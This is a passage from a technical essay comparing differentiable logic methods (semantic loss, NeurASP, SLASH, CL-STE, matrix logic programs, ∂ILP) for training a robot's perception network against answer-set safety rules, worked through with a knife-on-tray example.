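The paper's formula for "or" has no normaliser, although Ye and colleagues state that the outputs lie between 0 and 1. Two groundings that both score 1 would give 1 + γ ln 2. Cross-entropy is undefined for scores above 1, so the software presumably clips or rescales them somewhere. Extra groundings would still inflate scores below 1. In the paper's worked example the rule concludes "unsafe", so this inflation leads to false alarms. The training labels use the opposite convention, with 1 for a scene that complies. If a rule's head meant "complies", the inflation would hide violations.

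The results on speed and memory use support the case for graded rules. Ye and colleagues ran all the tasks, with 102 rules, on a single GPU, using both a reasoning graph like NEUMANN's and the older table of atoms and rules. At equal accuracy, the graph version trained 9.1 times faster, used 14.3 times less peak memory and produced verdicts 1.6 times faster. Both versions use truth scores, so the comparison shows the benefit of a better data structure but not how either version would compare with an exact solver.

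The paper tests only scene classification, although its title includes the words "Robot Control". Each scene is classified from one still photograph, so a knife half a metre from Ann gets the same score whether the arm is swinging towards her or away from her.

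## Turning answer-set rules into probabilities

Suppose Bob joins the scene, and the network gives `near(knife,bob)` a score of 0.5 as well. The rule about sharp objects now has two groundings that matter, one for each person, and with the product both score 0.342. The probabilistic sum combines them into a violation score of 0.567. But the engineer could also have written the rule in two steps:

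```
exposed(O) :- near(O,P), person(P).
violation  :- holding(O), sharp(O), exposed(O).
```

This version forbids exactly the same situations, but its violation score is 0.72 × 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.513, because `exposed(knife)` scores 0.75.

Discrepancies like this one are the strongest reason to compute exact probabilities. A safety loss should depend on what a rule forbids, not on how it is worded. The probability of a violation meets this requirement because it is a sum over the forbidden situations, which are the same for equivalent rules. An engineer can therefore split a long rule, add a helper atom or accidentally write `sharp(O)` twice without changing what the network learns. Anyone with enough labelled photographs can also test whether the probabilities are accurate, since about three in ten of the scenes that score 0.3 should be violations. There is no comparable test for a Łukasiewicz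 score of 0.3.

### Weighted model counting and semantic loss

If the network's outputs are independent probabilities, 0.513 is the correct figure. The robot holds a sharp knife with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684. The knife is near at least one of the two people with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and multiplying the two gives 0.513. The probabilistic sum is too high because it treats the groundings for Ann and Bob as independent events, although both depend on the same evidence about the gripper, the tray and the blade.

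The error grows with the number of people. With ten people, each near the knife with probability 0.5, the probabilistic sum is 0.985, while the exact probability is 0.683. The larger figure can't be right, because there is a 32% chance that the robot isn't holding a sharp knife.

Weighted model counting is the general way to compute such probabilities correctly. It adds up the probabilities of all truth assignments that satisfy a formula. Five atoms in the scene are uncertain (`gripped(tray)`, `on(knife,tray)`, `sharp(knife)` and the two `near` atoms), giving 2⁵ = 32 assignments. The probability of an assignment is a product with one factor for each atom: the atom's score if the assignment makes it true, or 1 minus the score if it makes it false. Only three assignments are violations: the robot holds the sharp knife near Ann, near Bob or near both. Each has probability 0.684 × 0.25 = 0.171,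 which again gives a total of 0.513. The probabilities of the other 29 assignments add up to 0.487.

Semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the negative logarithm of the constraint's weighted model count. For the robot's prohibition it is −ln 0.487, or about 0.72. The product penalty for Ann alone, 0.42, was already a semantic loss because a single grounding leaves nothing to count twice. Yang, Lee and Park (2022), in *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators*, say semantic loss achieved what were then state-of-the-art results in classification, including when only some examples had labels. An unlabelled example still provides a gradient because the constraint applies whatever the correct label is.

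### Compiling the count into a circuit

Listing 32 assignments is easy, but every further uncertain atom doubles the list. Compilation avoids the list by rearranging the sum into nested additions and multiplications. Write g, o and s for the scores of `gripped(tray)`, `on(knife,tray)` and `sharp(knife)`, and a and b for the scores of the knife being near Ann and near Bob. Then

P(safe) = (1 − g) + g × [(1 − o) + o × [(1 − s) + s × (1 − a) × (1 − b)]]

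In the formula, the scene is safe if the robot isn't gripping the tray. Otherwise, safety depends on whether the knife lies on the tray, and so on through the remaining atoms. Working outwards from the innermost bracket gives 0.25 for the two `near` atoms together, then 0.2875, 0.43 and finally 0.487.

An arithmetic circuit is a formula of this kind, stored as a graph so that parts of the calculation can share intermediate results. It is exact if additions only join cases that exclude each other and multiplications only join parts that share no atoms. The probabilistic sum breaks the second condition because it computes the probability of safety as (1 − 0.342) × (1 − 0.342), and both factors contain the gripper, the tray and the blade.

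DeepProbLog and the original semantic loss compile their constraints into sentential decision diagrams, a standard form of logical circuit that satisfies both conditions. Once the circuit exists, the software puts in the network's scores for each image and reads off the probability. Every step is an addition or a multiplication, so ordinary backpropagation yields the exact gradient. (The circuit can be exponentially large in the worst case, which limits how far the method scales.)

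The next table compares the exact penalty with the one from the probabilistic sum.

| | Exact probability | Product with probabilistic sum |
|---|---|---|
| Violation score v | 0.513 | 0.567 |
| Penalty −ln(1 − v) | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Slope of penalty in `gripped(tray)` | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| Slope of penalty in `on(knife,tray)` | 1.32 | 1.30 |
| Slope of penalty in `sharp(knife)` | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| Slope of penalty in `near(knife,ann)` | 0.70 | 1.04 |
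| Slope of penalty in `near(knife,bob)` | 0.70 | 1.04 |

The slopes for the three shared atoms hardly differ, even though the probabilistic sum counts these atoms twice. The slopes for the `near` atoms differ much more. With the probabilistic sum, the penalty splits into one term for Ann and another for Bob, so the slope for moving the knife away from Ann is 1.04 whether or not Bob is there. The exact slope is lower because moving the knife away from Ann helps less when it may still be near Bob. Putting the tray down protects both of them, and its advantage over moving the knife away from Ann is larger with the exact gradient.

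### The independence assumption

These probabilities are exact only if the network's outputs are independent of each other given the image. In *Scalable Neural-Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, Skryagin, Ochs and colleagues (2023) state this assumption for SLASH, their extension of NeurASP, and therefore multiply the outputs.

The outputs may not be independent, because they come from the same picture and can be wrong together. If Ann and Bob are standing side by side, both scores of 0.5 may reflect a single doubt about how far away the knife is. The knife is then near both of them or neither, and the probability of a violation is 0.342. If they are on opposite sides of a table and the knife must be near exactly one of them, the probability is 0.684. If we don't know how the five atoms depend on each other, it could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.8. The double-counting error was only 0.054,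 so wrongly assuming independence can easily cause a larger error than the one exact counting removes.

The independence assumption also distorts learning. Suppose the only uncertain atoms are whether the robot holds the knife, with score h, and whether the knife is near Ann, with score n, and the scene is labeled safe. The label implies only that at least one of the two atoms is false. Under independence, however, the probability of safety is 1 − hn, which reaches 1 only if h or n is zero. Setting both to 0.5 leaves a 25% chance of a violation, so training keeps adjusting the scores until one of them reaches zero, usually the one that started lower, even though the label doesn't indicate which atom is false.

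A single network output that covers several atoms at once would avoid both problems. For two people, one classifier could choose between "near neither", "near Ann only", "near Bob only" and "near both", but for ten people it would need 1,024 classes.

### NeurASP, step by step

Yang and colleagues compute the same kind of loss in NeurASP without building a circuit. They list the relevant situations with the ASP solver clingo, so the rules can use any ASP feature, including recursion and `not`.

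The first step turns each network output into a choice for the solver. In simplified notation, the program for the robot contains five lines like this one:

```
{ near(knife,ann,true) ; near(knife,ann,false) } = 1.
```

The `= 1` makes the solver pick exactly one of the two atoms. Together the five lines allow 32 combinations, which Yang and colleagues call total choices. For each total choice, the solver applies the rules and finds the resulting answer sets.

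NeurASP requires every total choice to have at least one answer set. An engineer therefore can't put the integrity constraint `:- violation.` in the program, because the three forbidden combinations would then have no answer set. The program can only derive `violation`, and the engineer has to attach the constraint to a training example as an observation. A photograph of a safe scene gets `:- violation.`, and a photograph of an unsafe scene gets `:- not violation.`, which rejects every answer set without a violation.

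Next, the solver lists the answer sets that agree with the observation, of which there are 29 for a safe scene. The probability of each answer set is the product of the network's probabilities for the choices in it. The probability of the observation, P(O), is the sum of these products, which is 0.487 in this example. Training maximises log P(O), which is the same as minimising the semantic loss.

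The last step is the gradient. Let p be the network's probability that atom c has the value v. Yang and colleagues prove that

∂ ln P(O) / ∂p = [Σ P(I) / P(c = v) − Σ P(I) / P(c = v′)] / P(O)

Both sums run over answer sets I that agree with the observation. In the left sum, c has the value v, and in the right sum, it has some other value v′. Dividing by P(c = v) removes the factor for c, so for a true-or-false atom each sum is the probability of the observation if c had that value. The scene is safe with probability 0.316 if the knife is near Ann and 0.658 if it isn't. The gradient for `near(knife,ann)` being true is therefore (0.316 − 0.658) / 0.487 = −0.70. This matches the circuit's slope, with the sign reversed because training raises the log-probability instead of lowering the penalty.

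With more than two values, the formula subtracts the sums for all the other values, so the result isn't the ordinary derivative. But if the network ends in a softmax, the usual function for turning raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1, the extra terms cancel and leave exactly twice the ordinary gradient, which changes only the step size.

An engineer still has to group the constraints carefully, because one observation may contain several constraints, but NeurASP multiplies the probabilities of separate observations. If the constraints about Ann and Bob go into one observation, the probability that the scene is safe is 0.487. Splitting them into two observations gives 0.658 × 0.658 = 0.433, which repeats the double-counting error.

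The standard test for NeurASP and its rivals is digit addition. A network sees two handwritten digits and learns to recognise them from their sum alone, much as the robot's network might learn "near" from verdicts on whole scenes. Rader and Russo (2026), in *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching*, give the example of a sum of 4, for which the solver lists five answer sets: 0 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 2, 3 and 1, and 4 and 0. If the network already gives 1 and 3 the highest probability, that answer set contributes most to the gradient. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, networks trained with NeurASP and DeepProbLog reached almost the same accuracy as each other, and both learned much faster than a network that classified the pair of images directly into the 19 possible sums.

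Rader and Russo also point out that the list of answer sets depends only on the label, not on the images. The digit task has 30,000 training examples but only 19 different sums, so 19 calls to the solver are enough. In a safety task with the labels "safe" and "unsafe", the list also depends on which objects and people are in the scene, so two calls are enough only for scenes that contain the same objects and people.

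### Using the constraints to correct perception

Yang and colleagues also use the solver after training, to correct a network's mistakes. In one experiment, a network reads the digits in a picture of a Sudoku puzzle. After training on 15 pictures, it read 15% of the boards without a mistake. This rose to 49% when the solver rejected readings that broke the Sudoku rules, and to 71% when the solver also rejected readings that left the puzzle without a solution. After training on 25 pictures, the network made no mistakes, so the solver had none to correct.

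This works because a printed Sudoku puzzle never breaks the rules, so a reading that breaks them must be wrong. A safety rule can't correct perception in this way, because it states what the robot ought to do, and the robot can break it. If an engineer applied the robot's prohibition like a Sudoku rule, the solver would return the most probable safe scene, in which the robot holds the sharp knife near neither Ann nor Bob. Assuming that the scene is safe lowers the probability that the knife is near Ann from 0.5 to 0.32 without any new evidence from the camera, so the system would be less likely to detect the very situation the rule was meant to catch.

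### When one choice has several answer sets

So far each total choice has had exactly one answer set. ASP also allows programs that leave some matters open. Suppose the prohibition has the exception `not sheathed(O)`, and there is no sensor for sheaths, so the engineer writes:

```
{ sheathed(knife) }.
```

Each of the 32 total choices now has two answer sets, one with a sheath and one without. NeurASP divides the probability of a total choice equally among its answer sets. The probability of a violation therefore falls from 0.513 to 0.257, even though no one has checked whether there is a sheath.

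The equal split keeps the total at 1, but it is a convention that isn't based on any facts about knives. If the engineer lists three kinds of sheath as alternatives to a bare blade, each total choice has four answer sets and the probability of a violation drops to 0.128. So the original argument for exactness holds only in part, because the result stays the same when a rule is reworded but changes when the unknown possibilities are described in finer detail.

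A cautious engineer would count a total choice as a violation if any of its answer sets contains a violation, which brings the figure back to 0.513. Alternatively, the engineer could remove the open choice and give the sheath an explicit probability, even a rough one. Rader and Russo's version of the formula omits the division, which makes no difference when every total choice has exactly one answer set, as in digit addition.

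### What SLASH changes

Skryagin and colleagues keep NeurASP's overall procedure and gradient formula but change three things in SLASH. The most visible change is that a predicate can be a probabilistic circuit as well as a neural network. A probabilistic circuit represents the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes and can be queried in either direction. It can also be used to estimate how likely the image itself is, which could help a robot detect that a scene is unlike anything in its training data. SLASH still doesn't model the dependence between different atoms, because it multiplies the probabilities of separate predicates just as NeurASP does.

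SLASH's published formula also uses a different normaliser. It divides the probability of an answer set by the number of neural predicates in it, whereas NeurASP divides by the number of answer sets that share a total choice. In the robot's scene, with five uncertain atoms, every probability would be five times too small, so "safe" and "unsafe" would add up to 0.2. The gradient is unaffected, since the factor of 5 appears in both the numerator and the denominator, but a threshold such as "stop if the probability of a violation exceeds 0.3" would never trigger. SLASH also counts a total choice with two answer sets twice, because it doesn't split the choice's probability between them.

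The third change is pruning. As training progresses, a network usually puts nearly all its probability on a few outcomes, and only one combination of outcomes matches the picture. Before calling the solver, SLASH therefore keeps only the most likely outcomes for each predicate, enough for their probabilities to total 99%. This removes almost nothing at the start of training, when all outcomes are about equally likely, but later it shortens the list of answer sets considerably.

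Pruning is sensible for a classification benchmark, but for a safety rule the rare outcome may be the one that matters. If the robot carries the knife through a canteen with fifty people, and the network gives a probability of 0.008 that the knife is near any given person, then "not near" covers more than 99% for every person. Pruning therefore removes all fifty "near" outcomes, and the probability of a violation becomes zero. Without pruning, it is 0.684 × (1 − 0.992⁵⁰), or about 0.23.

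Skryagin and colleagues tested the pruned system on questions about real photographs, such as which object in the picture is used to control traffic. They compared it with Scallop, which keeps only the most probable proofs. After training on two-clause questions, SLASH scored 77.8 on new two-clause questions and Scallop scored 76.5. On six-clause questions, SLASH scored 64.9 and Scallop 77.0. After training on questions of all lengths, SLASH still scored lower overall, at 70.9 compared with Scallop's 82.7. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pruning, because Scallop also prunes, but it suggests that SLASH has trouble with longer chains of conditions.

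### Rounding the outputs: the straight-through estimator

Yang, Lee and Park, two of whom also worked on NeurASP, developed CL-STE, a method that needs much less computation. It rounds each output to true or false, checks the constraint on the rounded values, and uses a substitute for the gradient, so it never computes the probability of the constraint.

The input has to be a list of clauses, each of which is a set of conditions joined by "or". For the robot there are two, once the engineer has replaced `holding` with the ways of holding the knife:

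- not `gripped(tray)`, or not `on(knife,tray)`, or not `sharp(knife)`, or not `near(knife,ann)`
- not `gripped(tray)`, or not `on(knife,tray)`, or not `sharp(knife)`, or not `near(knife,bob)`

Scores of 0.5 or more round to 1, and lower scores round to 0. Rounding has zero slope almost everywhere, which was the original obstacle to training on a yes-or-no rule. A straight-through estimator avoids this by using the rounded value in the forward calculation and treating the slope of rounding as 1 in the backward calculation. Yang, Lee and Park justify this by replacing each flat part of the step function with a row of tiny teeth that each rise with slope 1 and then drop back. As the teeth get smaller, the function approaches the original step, but its slope remains 1 wherever it is defined.

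The loss has three parts. The first counts the violated clauses to which a known fact can be applied directly. For example, if the gripper, the tray and the blade are all known facts, the clause about Ann leaves only the possibility that the knife isn't near her, and this part pushes that score down. The second is the fraction of all clauses that the rounded values violate. The third is always zero but has a nonzero gradient, which pushes the scores in satisfied clauses further towards the side they are already on. A separate term keeps the network's raw outputs from growing too large. Yang, Lee and Park prove that the three parts sum to zero exactly when the rounded values satisfy every clause.

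In the robot's scene all five scores round to 1, so both clauses are violated. If there are no known facts, the gradient is 0.5 for each `near` atom and 1 for each of the three shared atoms, because they occur in both violated clauses. The scores affect the gradient only through rounding, so a network that outputs 0.51 for `near(knife,ann)` gets the same gradient as one that outputs 0.99.

If both `near` scores now fall from 0.5 to 0.49, they round to 0, both clauses are satisfied, and the loss drops from 1 to 0. The exact probability of a violation barely changes, from 0.513 to 0.506. Training would then continue to lower the `near` scores, because of the part that reinforces existing values, but it would also raise the score of `gripped(tray)`. The proof is correct, but it is about the rounded values, so the loss can be zero even when a violation is more likely than not.

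Despite this crude gradient, CL-STE reached 97.5% accuracy on digit addition, compared with 97.9% for NeurASP and 98.4% for DeepProbLog. On sums of three-digit numbers it reached 97.8%, while the other two failed to finish within a day. Accuracy also depended heavily on what was rounded. In a task where the network had to learn digits from whether a given digit appeared among five images, rounding the probabilities gave 95% accuracy, but rounding the raw outputs with the same estimator gave 51%, with a standard deviation of 25 points.

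The Sudoku experiment is more revealing for safety. Yang, Lee and Park trained a network to solve puzzles using 8,991 clauses, without showing it any solutions. It solved 93.7% of the test puzzles, compared with 66.5% for the same network trained with NeurASP and 23.3% when trained with ordinary labels. These figures depend on a procedure that repeatedly fills in the most certain cell and feeds the board back to the network. When the network had to fill in all the cells at once, it solved only 2.4% of the puzzles. A robot controller that has to output a complete action at once would be closer to this second case.

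CL-STE handles each clause separately and adds up the gradients. The paper compares this to local search and notes that the gradient may miss how the clauses interact. In exchange, the method needs no solver and can process large batches on a GPU.

### Writing the rules as matrices

Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Differentiable Logic Programming for Distant Supervision*, also use no solver, but they start from logic-program rules instead of clauses. They build on the matrix methods that Sato and colleagues used to search for answer sets. Those methods adjusted the truth values directly, whereas Takemura and Inoue use gradient descent to adjust the weights of a neural network.

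They store the rules in two matrices of zeros and ones. Q has a row for each rule and records which atoms occur in its body, with separate columns for atoms under `not`. D has a row for each atom and records which rules have that atom as their head. A vector w contains every atom's score followed by 1 minus that score, so that the `not` columns also have something to refer to. One application of the rules is then

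h = min₁(D(1 − min₁(Q(1 − w))))

where min₁ caps every entry at 1. The calculation again runs from the inside out. Q(1 − w) counts the false conditions in each rule's body. Capping the count at 1 and subtracting it from 1 gives 1 if the whole body is true and 0 otherwise. D then adds up the true bodies for each head, and the outer cap turns any positive count into 1.

Integrity constraints, which have no heads, get their own matrix C. The expression 1 − min₁(C(1 − w)) is 1 for each violated constraint, meaning one whose body is true. The loss uses cross-entropy to compare the derived atoms with the label and the list of violations with zero. When all scores are exactly 0 or 1, the loss is zero only if the rules derive the correct atoms and no constraint is violated.

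Takemura and Inoue acknowledge that the method has a clear meaning only for strict values, and they suggest looking for a connection with fuzzy logic. The connection is close, because for scores between 0 and 1, subtracting the capped sum of the shortfalls from 1 is exactly the Łukasiewicz t-norm, and the capped sum over rules is the Łukasiewicz "or". The method therefore shares that t-norm's weakness. In the robot's scene, the loss and its gradient are zero once both `near` scores fall to 0.35, although the exact probability of a violation at that point is still 0.395.

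In the experiments, the matrix method was about as accurate as NeurASP and DeepProbLog on the addition tasks. On a task that required recognising arithmetic operators, it reached 99.5%, compared with 80.9% for NeurASP and 87.8% for DeepProbLog. This difference probably comes from the training set-up, because Yang, Lee and Park report 100% for both rivals on the same task. The matrix method was less accurate than its rivals when the network had to learn from whether a digit appeared among three images, reaching 87.8% at best against 91.7% for NeurASP.

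With five images, writing the background knowledge as rules gave 86.3%, and writing it as constraints gave 86.4%. Using both gave only 69.5%, although the constraints add nothing that the rules don't already imply. Takemura and Inoue suspect that the two parts of the loss need rebalancing. An exact loss would not have this problem, because repeating a requirement doesn't change the set of situations that satisfy it.

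### Rules that depend on themselves

The remaining difference between these methods concerns stable and supported models. It affects only rules that depend on themselves, but those can be important for safety. Takemura and Inoue's small example of the problem becomes quite alarming when its three letters are replaced with words:

```
clear :- confirmed, not stop.
clear :- clear.
stop  :- not clear.
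```

Consider a program with three rules. The first makes the robot's path clear if a sensor has confirmed it and there is no order to stop. The second makes the path clear if it is clear. Under the third, the robot is ordered to stop if the path is not clear. Without confirmation, the only stable model is {stop}, but {clear} is a supported model because the body of the second rule is true in it. An engineer is unlikely to write the second rule on purpose, but a loop that runs through several rules, like that of the two interlocks, is much harder to spot.

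NeurASP and SLASH rely on clingo for this, which returns only stable models, so the robot stops. Takemura and Inoue's formula captures supported models, so {clear} passes. They prove that h agrees with the assumed truth values exactly when those values form a supported model. Their training loss applies the rules once per example and compares the derived atoms only with the label. To use the stacking rule, the engineer would have to supply `holding(tray)` as an input or unfold the rule to a fixed height.

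With CL-STE the answer depends on how somebody translated the program into clauses. Translating each rule as "the body is false or the head is true" allows even more than the supported models, including one in which `clear` and `stop` are both true. Translating the if-and-only-if reading gives the supported models. Adding loop formulas gives the stable ones. In this example, the loop formula amounts to two constraints:

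```
:- clear, not confirmed.
:- clear, stop.
```

Both would also fit into Takemura and Inoue's constraint matrix. This repair is practical if a program has only a few known loops.

How much the difference matters depends on what the recursive rule is for. The rule about stacks doesn't use `not`, and in a program without `not`, every atom in the stable model is also in every supported model. A method based on supported models may therefore raise a false alarm in the circular scene with the tray and the box, but it can't overlook anything the robot is holding. The rules for `clear` grant a permission, so a self-supporting atom there removes a safeguard.

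A circuit compiled from the if-and-only-if reading would count the scene with the tray and the box twice, once with `holding` false for both and once with it true for both, so the probabilities would no longer add up to 1. ProbLog, the language DeepProbLog is based on, therefore breaks such loops before it compiles a program.

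## Learning the rules with differentiable ILP

Graded penalties and exact probabilities both start from rules that somebody has written, and neither can make up for a missing rule, such as the one about stacks. The best argument for learning rules from examples is that nobody can list every hazard beforehand, but people often recognise a hazard when they see it. Someone who sees a knife on a carried tray will say that the robot is carrying a knife, even if they never thought to write a rule for that case.

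An ordinary neural classifier could learn from the same examples, but its knowledge would be spread over many weights. A learned rule is a line of text that a safety officer can read, test on awkward cases and reject. Learning rules from examples is an old idea. According to *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), programmers wrote the rules of the early expert systems MYCIN and XCON by hand, while GASOIL and BMT got theirs from software that learned decision trees from examples. Those trees couldn't express relations between objects or use background knowledge. Inductive logic programming (ILP) grew out of attempts to remove these limits.

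### The ILP task

An ILP problem consists of background facts, positive examples that the learned rules must derive, and negative examples that they must not derive. To learn what "holding" means, the engineer might supply this:

```
Background:  gripped(tray).  on(knife,tray).  on(cup,table).
Positive:    holding(tray).  holding(knife).
Negative:    holding(cup).   holding(table).
```

A solution is any set of rules that, together with the background facts, derives all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The gripper rule and the stacking rule together form a solution. The two bare facts `holding(tray)` and `holding(knife)` would also fit the examples but would be useless in the next scene, so ILP systems restrict the form a rule can take.

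Classical ILP treats these requirements as strict. If someone mislabels the cup as held, the correct rules no longer count as a solution. Evans and Grefenstette designed ∂ILP to tolerate such errors by minimising a loss instead.

### From templates to weighted clauses

∂ILP first generates every candidate rule (or clause) that fits a template, then learns which ones to use. The template sets how many variables a rule's body may have beyond those in its head, and whether the body may use predicates that other rules define. It also sets the number of rounds of forward chaining, T, and any auxiliary predicates the system may invent. Each predicate gets exactly two clauses, each with its own template.

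For `holding`, suppose the template for clause 1 allows no extra variables and only the given predicates `gripped` and `on`. The template for clause 2 allows one extra variable and requires a predicate that rules define, which here can only be `holding` itself. ∂ILP discards clauses whose head variable is missing from the body, clauses that repeat their own head in the body, and duplicates. This leaves three candidates for clause 1 and four for clause 2:

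```
Clause 1
holding(X) :- gripped(X), gripped(X).
holding(X) :- gripped(X), on(X,X).
holding(X) :- on(X,X), on(X,X).

Clause 2
holding(X) :- on(X,Y), holding(Y).
holding(X) :- on(Y,X), holding(Y).
holding(X) :- gripped(X), holding(Y).
holding(X) :- on(X,X), holding(Y).
```

Some atoms are repeated because every body must have exactly two atoms, and `gripped(X), gripped(X)` means the same as `gripped(X)` alone. The correct program consists of the top line of each list.

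There are 3 × 4 = 12 ways to choose one clause from each list, and ∂ILP gives each pair its own weight W. A softmax turns the weights into probabilities:

P(j,k) = exp(W(j,k)) / Σ exp(W(j′,k′))

Training can change only these 12 weights. Giving each clause its own weight would take only 3 + 4 = 7. Evans and Grefenstette tried that first, but reluctantly gave it up because it kept getting stuck on harder tasks, where the conclusions of two clauses for the same predicate overwrote each other. Weighting pairs instead requires many more weights. In the paper's small example of learning which points in a graph are connected, the templates produce 8 and 58 clauses, which make 8 × 58 = 464 pairs.

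Soft forward chaining then runs with all the pairs at once. The background facts start at 1 and everything else at 0. In each round, the software applies both clauses of a pair to the current scores and keeps the higher result for each atom. It averages the results over all pairs, weighted by their probabilities, and merges the average with the previous scores. If **a**ₜ contains the scores after t rounds and **c**ₜ(j,k) the conclusions of one pair, then

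**b**ₜ = Σ P(j,k) × **c**ₜ(j,k)

**a**ₜ₊₁ = **a**ₜ + **b**ₜ − **a**ₜ × **b**ₜ

Suppose all 12 pairs start with equal probability. Four of them contain the gripper rule, so `holding(tray)` scores 4/12, or 0.33, after the first round. Three contain the stacking rule, so `holding(knife)` scores 3/12 × 0.33, or 0.083, in the second round. The cross-entropy loss for a positive example is the negative logarithm of its score, which is 2.48 for the knife. Gradient descent lowers this loss by raising the weights of pairs that contain the stacking rule. For the tray, it raises the weights of pairs that contain the gripper rule, so only the correct pair, which contains both rules, gets both increases.

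Evans and Grefenstette train for 6,000 steps from random starting weights, using a random sample of the examples at each step. Where they can, they also supply several sets of background facts, so that the system is less likely to learn a pattern that happens to hold in only one of them.

### The index tensor and the probabilistic sum

To apply a clause quickly, the software needs to know which atoms can support which conclusions. It stores this in an index tensor, a three-dimensional table of whole numbers that it builds once before training. For the stacking rule and the conclusion `holding(knife)`, the table lists one pair of atoms for each object that Y could stand for:

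| Y | Pair of supporting atoms |
|---|---|
| knife | `on(knife,knife)`, `holding(knife)` |
| tray | `on(knife,tray)`, `holding(tray)` |
| cup | `on(knife,cup)`, `holding(cup)` |
| table | `on(knife,table)`, `holding(table)` |

In every round the software looks up the current scores of these atoms, multiplies the two scores in each pair, and takes the largest product. Unused entries point to a dummy atom whose score is always 0. Matching atoms to a clause is a yes-or-no operation without a gradient, but training doesn't need one for this step because the matches depend only on the clause, not on the weights. Each extra variable multiplies the length of the list by the number of objects.

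The formula for **a**ₜ₊₁ merges old and new scores with the probabilistic sum. Evans and Grefenstette first used the maximum, which passes a gradient only to the larger of the two scores. The system learned to tell even from odd numbers in 34% of runs with the maximum and 100% with the probabilistic sum.

The probabilistic sum still inflates scores because it counts the same evidence again in every round. The effect is small when the facts are exact and the program is nearly certain, since the scores are then close to 0 or 1. With uncertain input from a camera, the inflation remains after training.

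### What the restrictions exclude

∂ILP learns only a narrow class of Datalog programs, and each restriction affects safety rules differently.

**Two atoms in each body.** The robot's prohibition has four conditions, so ∂ILP would have to split it with invented predicates:

```
violation  :- armed(O), exposed(O).
armed(O)   :- holding(O), sharp(O).
exposed(O) :- near(O,P), person(P).
```

Any longer rule can be split in this way, so in principle the system can still express it. But it would have to discover `armed` and `exposed` from labels that mark only whether each scene is a violation. If it also had to learn `holding`, it would be learning four predicates at once. ∂ILP failed most often on Fizz, the only one of the 20 benchmark tasks that requires learning three.

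**Predicates can take at most two arguments.** Evans and Grefenstette imposed this limit to save memory. It allows `near(knife,ann)` but not `near(knife,ann,noon)`, so ∂ILP can't directly learn a rule about how long the knife has been near Ann. ∂ILP also can't use a predicate such as `between(arm,ann,exit)`. An engineer could introduce an object for each event and describe it with several two-argument facts, but every additional object enlarges the index tensor.

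**Learned clauses can't contain constants**, so a rule can't mention Ann, loading bay 3 or a speed of 0.25 metres per second. If only bay 3 is off limits, the engineer has to supply a fact such as `restricted(bay3)`, and a speed limit needs a ready-made predicate such as `fast`. For safety this is partly an advantage, because ∂ILP is, as Evans and Grefenstette put it, "doomed to generalise", and can't memorise that knives are dangerous only near Ann.

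**The lack of negation** is the most serious restriction, because exceptions and permissions usually depend on "not". ∂ILP can't learn that a knife is dangerous when it is not sheathed. If a camera can see the property, the engineer could train a network to score the opposite predicate, `bare(O)`. That doesn't help with a permission that depends on the absence of a derived danger, such as "the arm may move if no rule derives a violation". ∂ILP can therefore learn an answer-set program only if it is also a Datalog program.

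### The experiments of 2018

Evans and Grefenstette tested ∂ILP on 20 small tasks involving numbers, lists, family trees and graphs, and ran each task from 200 random starting points. A run counted as a success if the mean squared error on new data was below 0.0001. On eleven tasks, every run succeeded. The table gives the percentage of successful runs for seven of the tasks, along with results for other choices of "and" and for merging scores by maximum.

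| Task | Predicates to learn | ∂ILP | "And" as minimum | Łukasiewicz "and" | Merging by maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point lies on a cycle in a graph | 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Even, using an invented "odd" | 2 | 100 | 44 | 52 | 34 |
| Grandparent | 2 | 96.5 | 61 | 0 | 96.5 |
| Uncle | 2 | 70 | 60.5 | 0 | 68 |
| Even, using an invented "plus two" | 2 | 48.5 | 28 | 6 | 20.5 |
| Buzz (divisible by 5) | 2 | 14 | 35 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
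| Fizz (divisible by 3) | 3 | 10 | 1.5 | 0 | 5.5 |

The Buzz result is uncertain because the paper's text gives a success rate of 30% and its table gives 14%. In the table, the minimum did better than the product on this task, although Evans and Grefenstette write that the product consistently did better. Metagol, a leading symbolic ILP system at the time, solved 17 of the 20 tasks and went into infinite loops on the other three. Its comparison with differentiable ILP is only rough because the two systems need different kinds of templates.

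Evans and Grefenstette suggest a reasonable way to handle a failure rate of nine runs in ten, which would otherwise seem disqualifying for a safety system. The engineer can run the system a hundred times and keep the program with the lowest training loss. The chance that all hundred runs fail is less than 1 in 30,000. They add that choosing by training loss is unlikely to cause overfitting, because the system can express only general rules.

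This works for arithmetic, where few general rules fit the examples. Fizz needed only the numbers 0 to 6 for training, and the learned program applies to numbers of any size. Workplaces have many more accidental patterns. If every sharp tool in the training scenes has a red handle, and `red_handle` is one of the available predicates, a rule about red handles is as general as a rule about sharpness and has the same training loss. The red-handle rule doesn't cover a knife with a black handle.

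For the tests with wrong labels, Evans and Grefenstette moved a random share of the positive examples to the negative set and vice versa, and kept these errors fixed throughout training. The figures are mean squared errors on the test data; always answering 0.5 would give an error of 0.25.

| Task | 5% wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 0 | 0 | 0.117 | 0.425 |
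| Less than | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.071 |
| List member | 0 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
| Son | 0 | 0.065 | 0.171 | 0.400 |
| Connected | 0 | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.250 |
| Undirected edge | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.032 |

The paper's text reports perfect answers on five of the six tasks with 10% wrong labels, but its table shows zero error on only four. Either result is far better than classical ILP, which can fail because of a single wrong label. But these wrong labels were random, whereas people who label safety scenes tend to repeat the same mistake. If annotators look only at what the gripper is touching, they will mark every knife on a tray it is holding as "not held". ∂ILP would then learn the same incomplete rule that learning from examples was supposed to correct.

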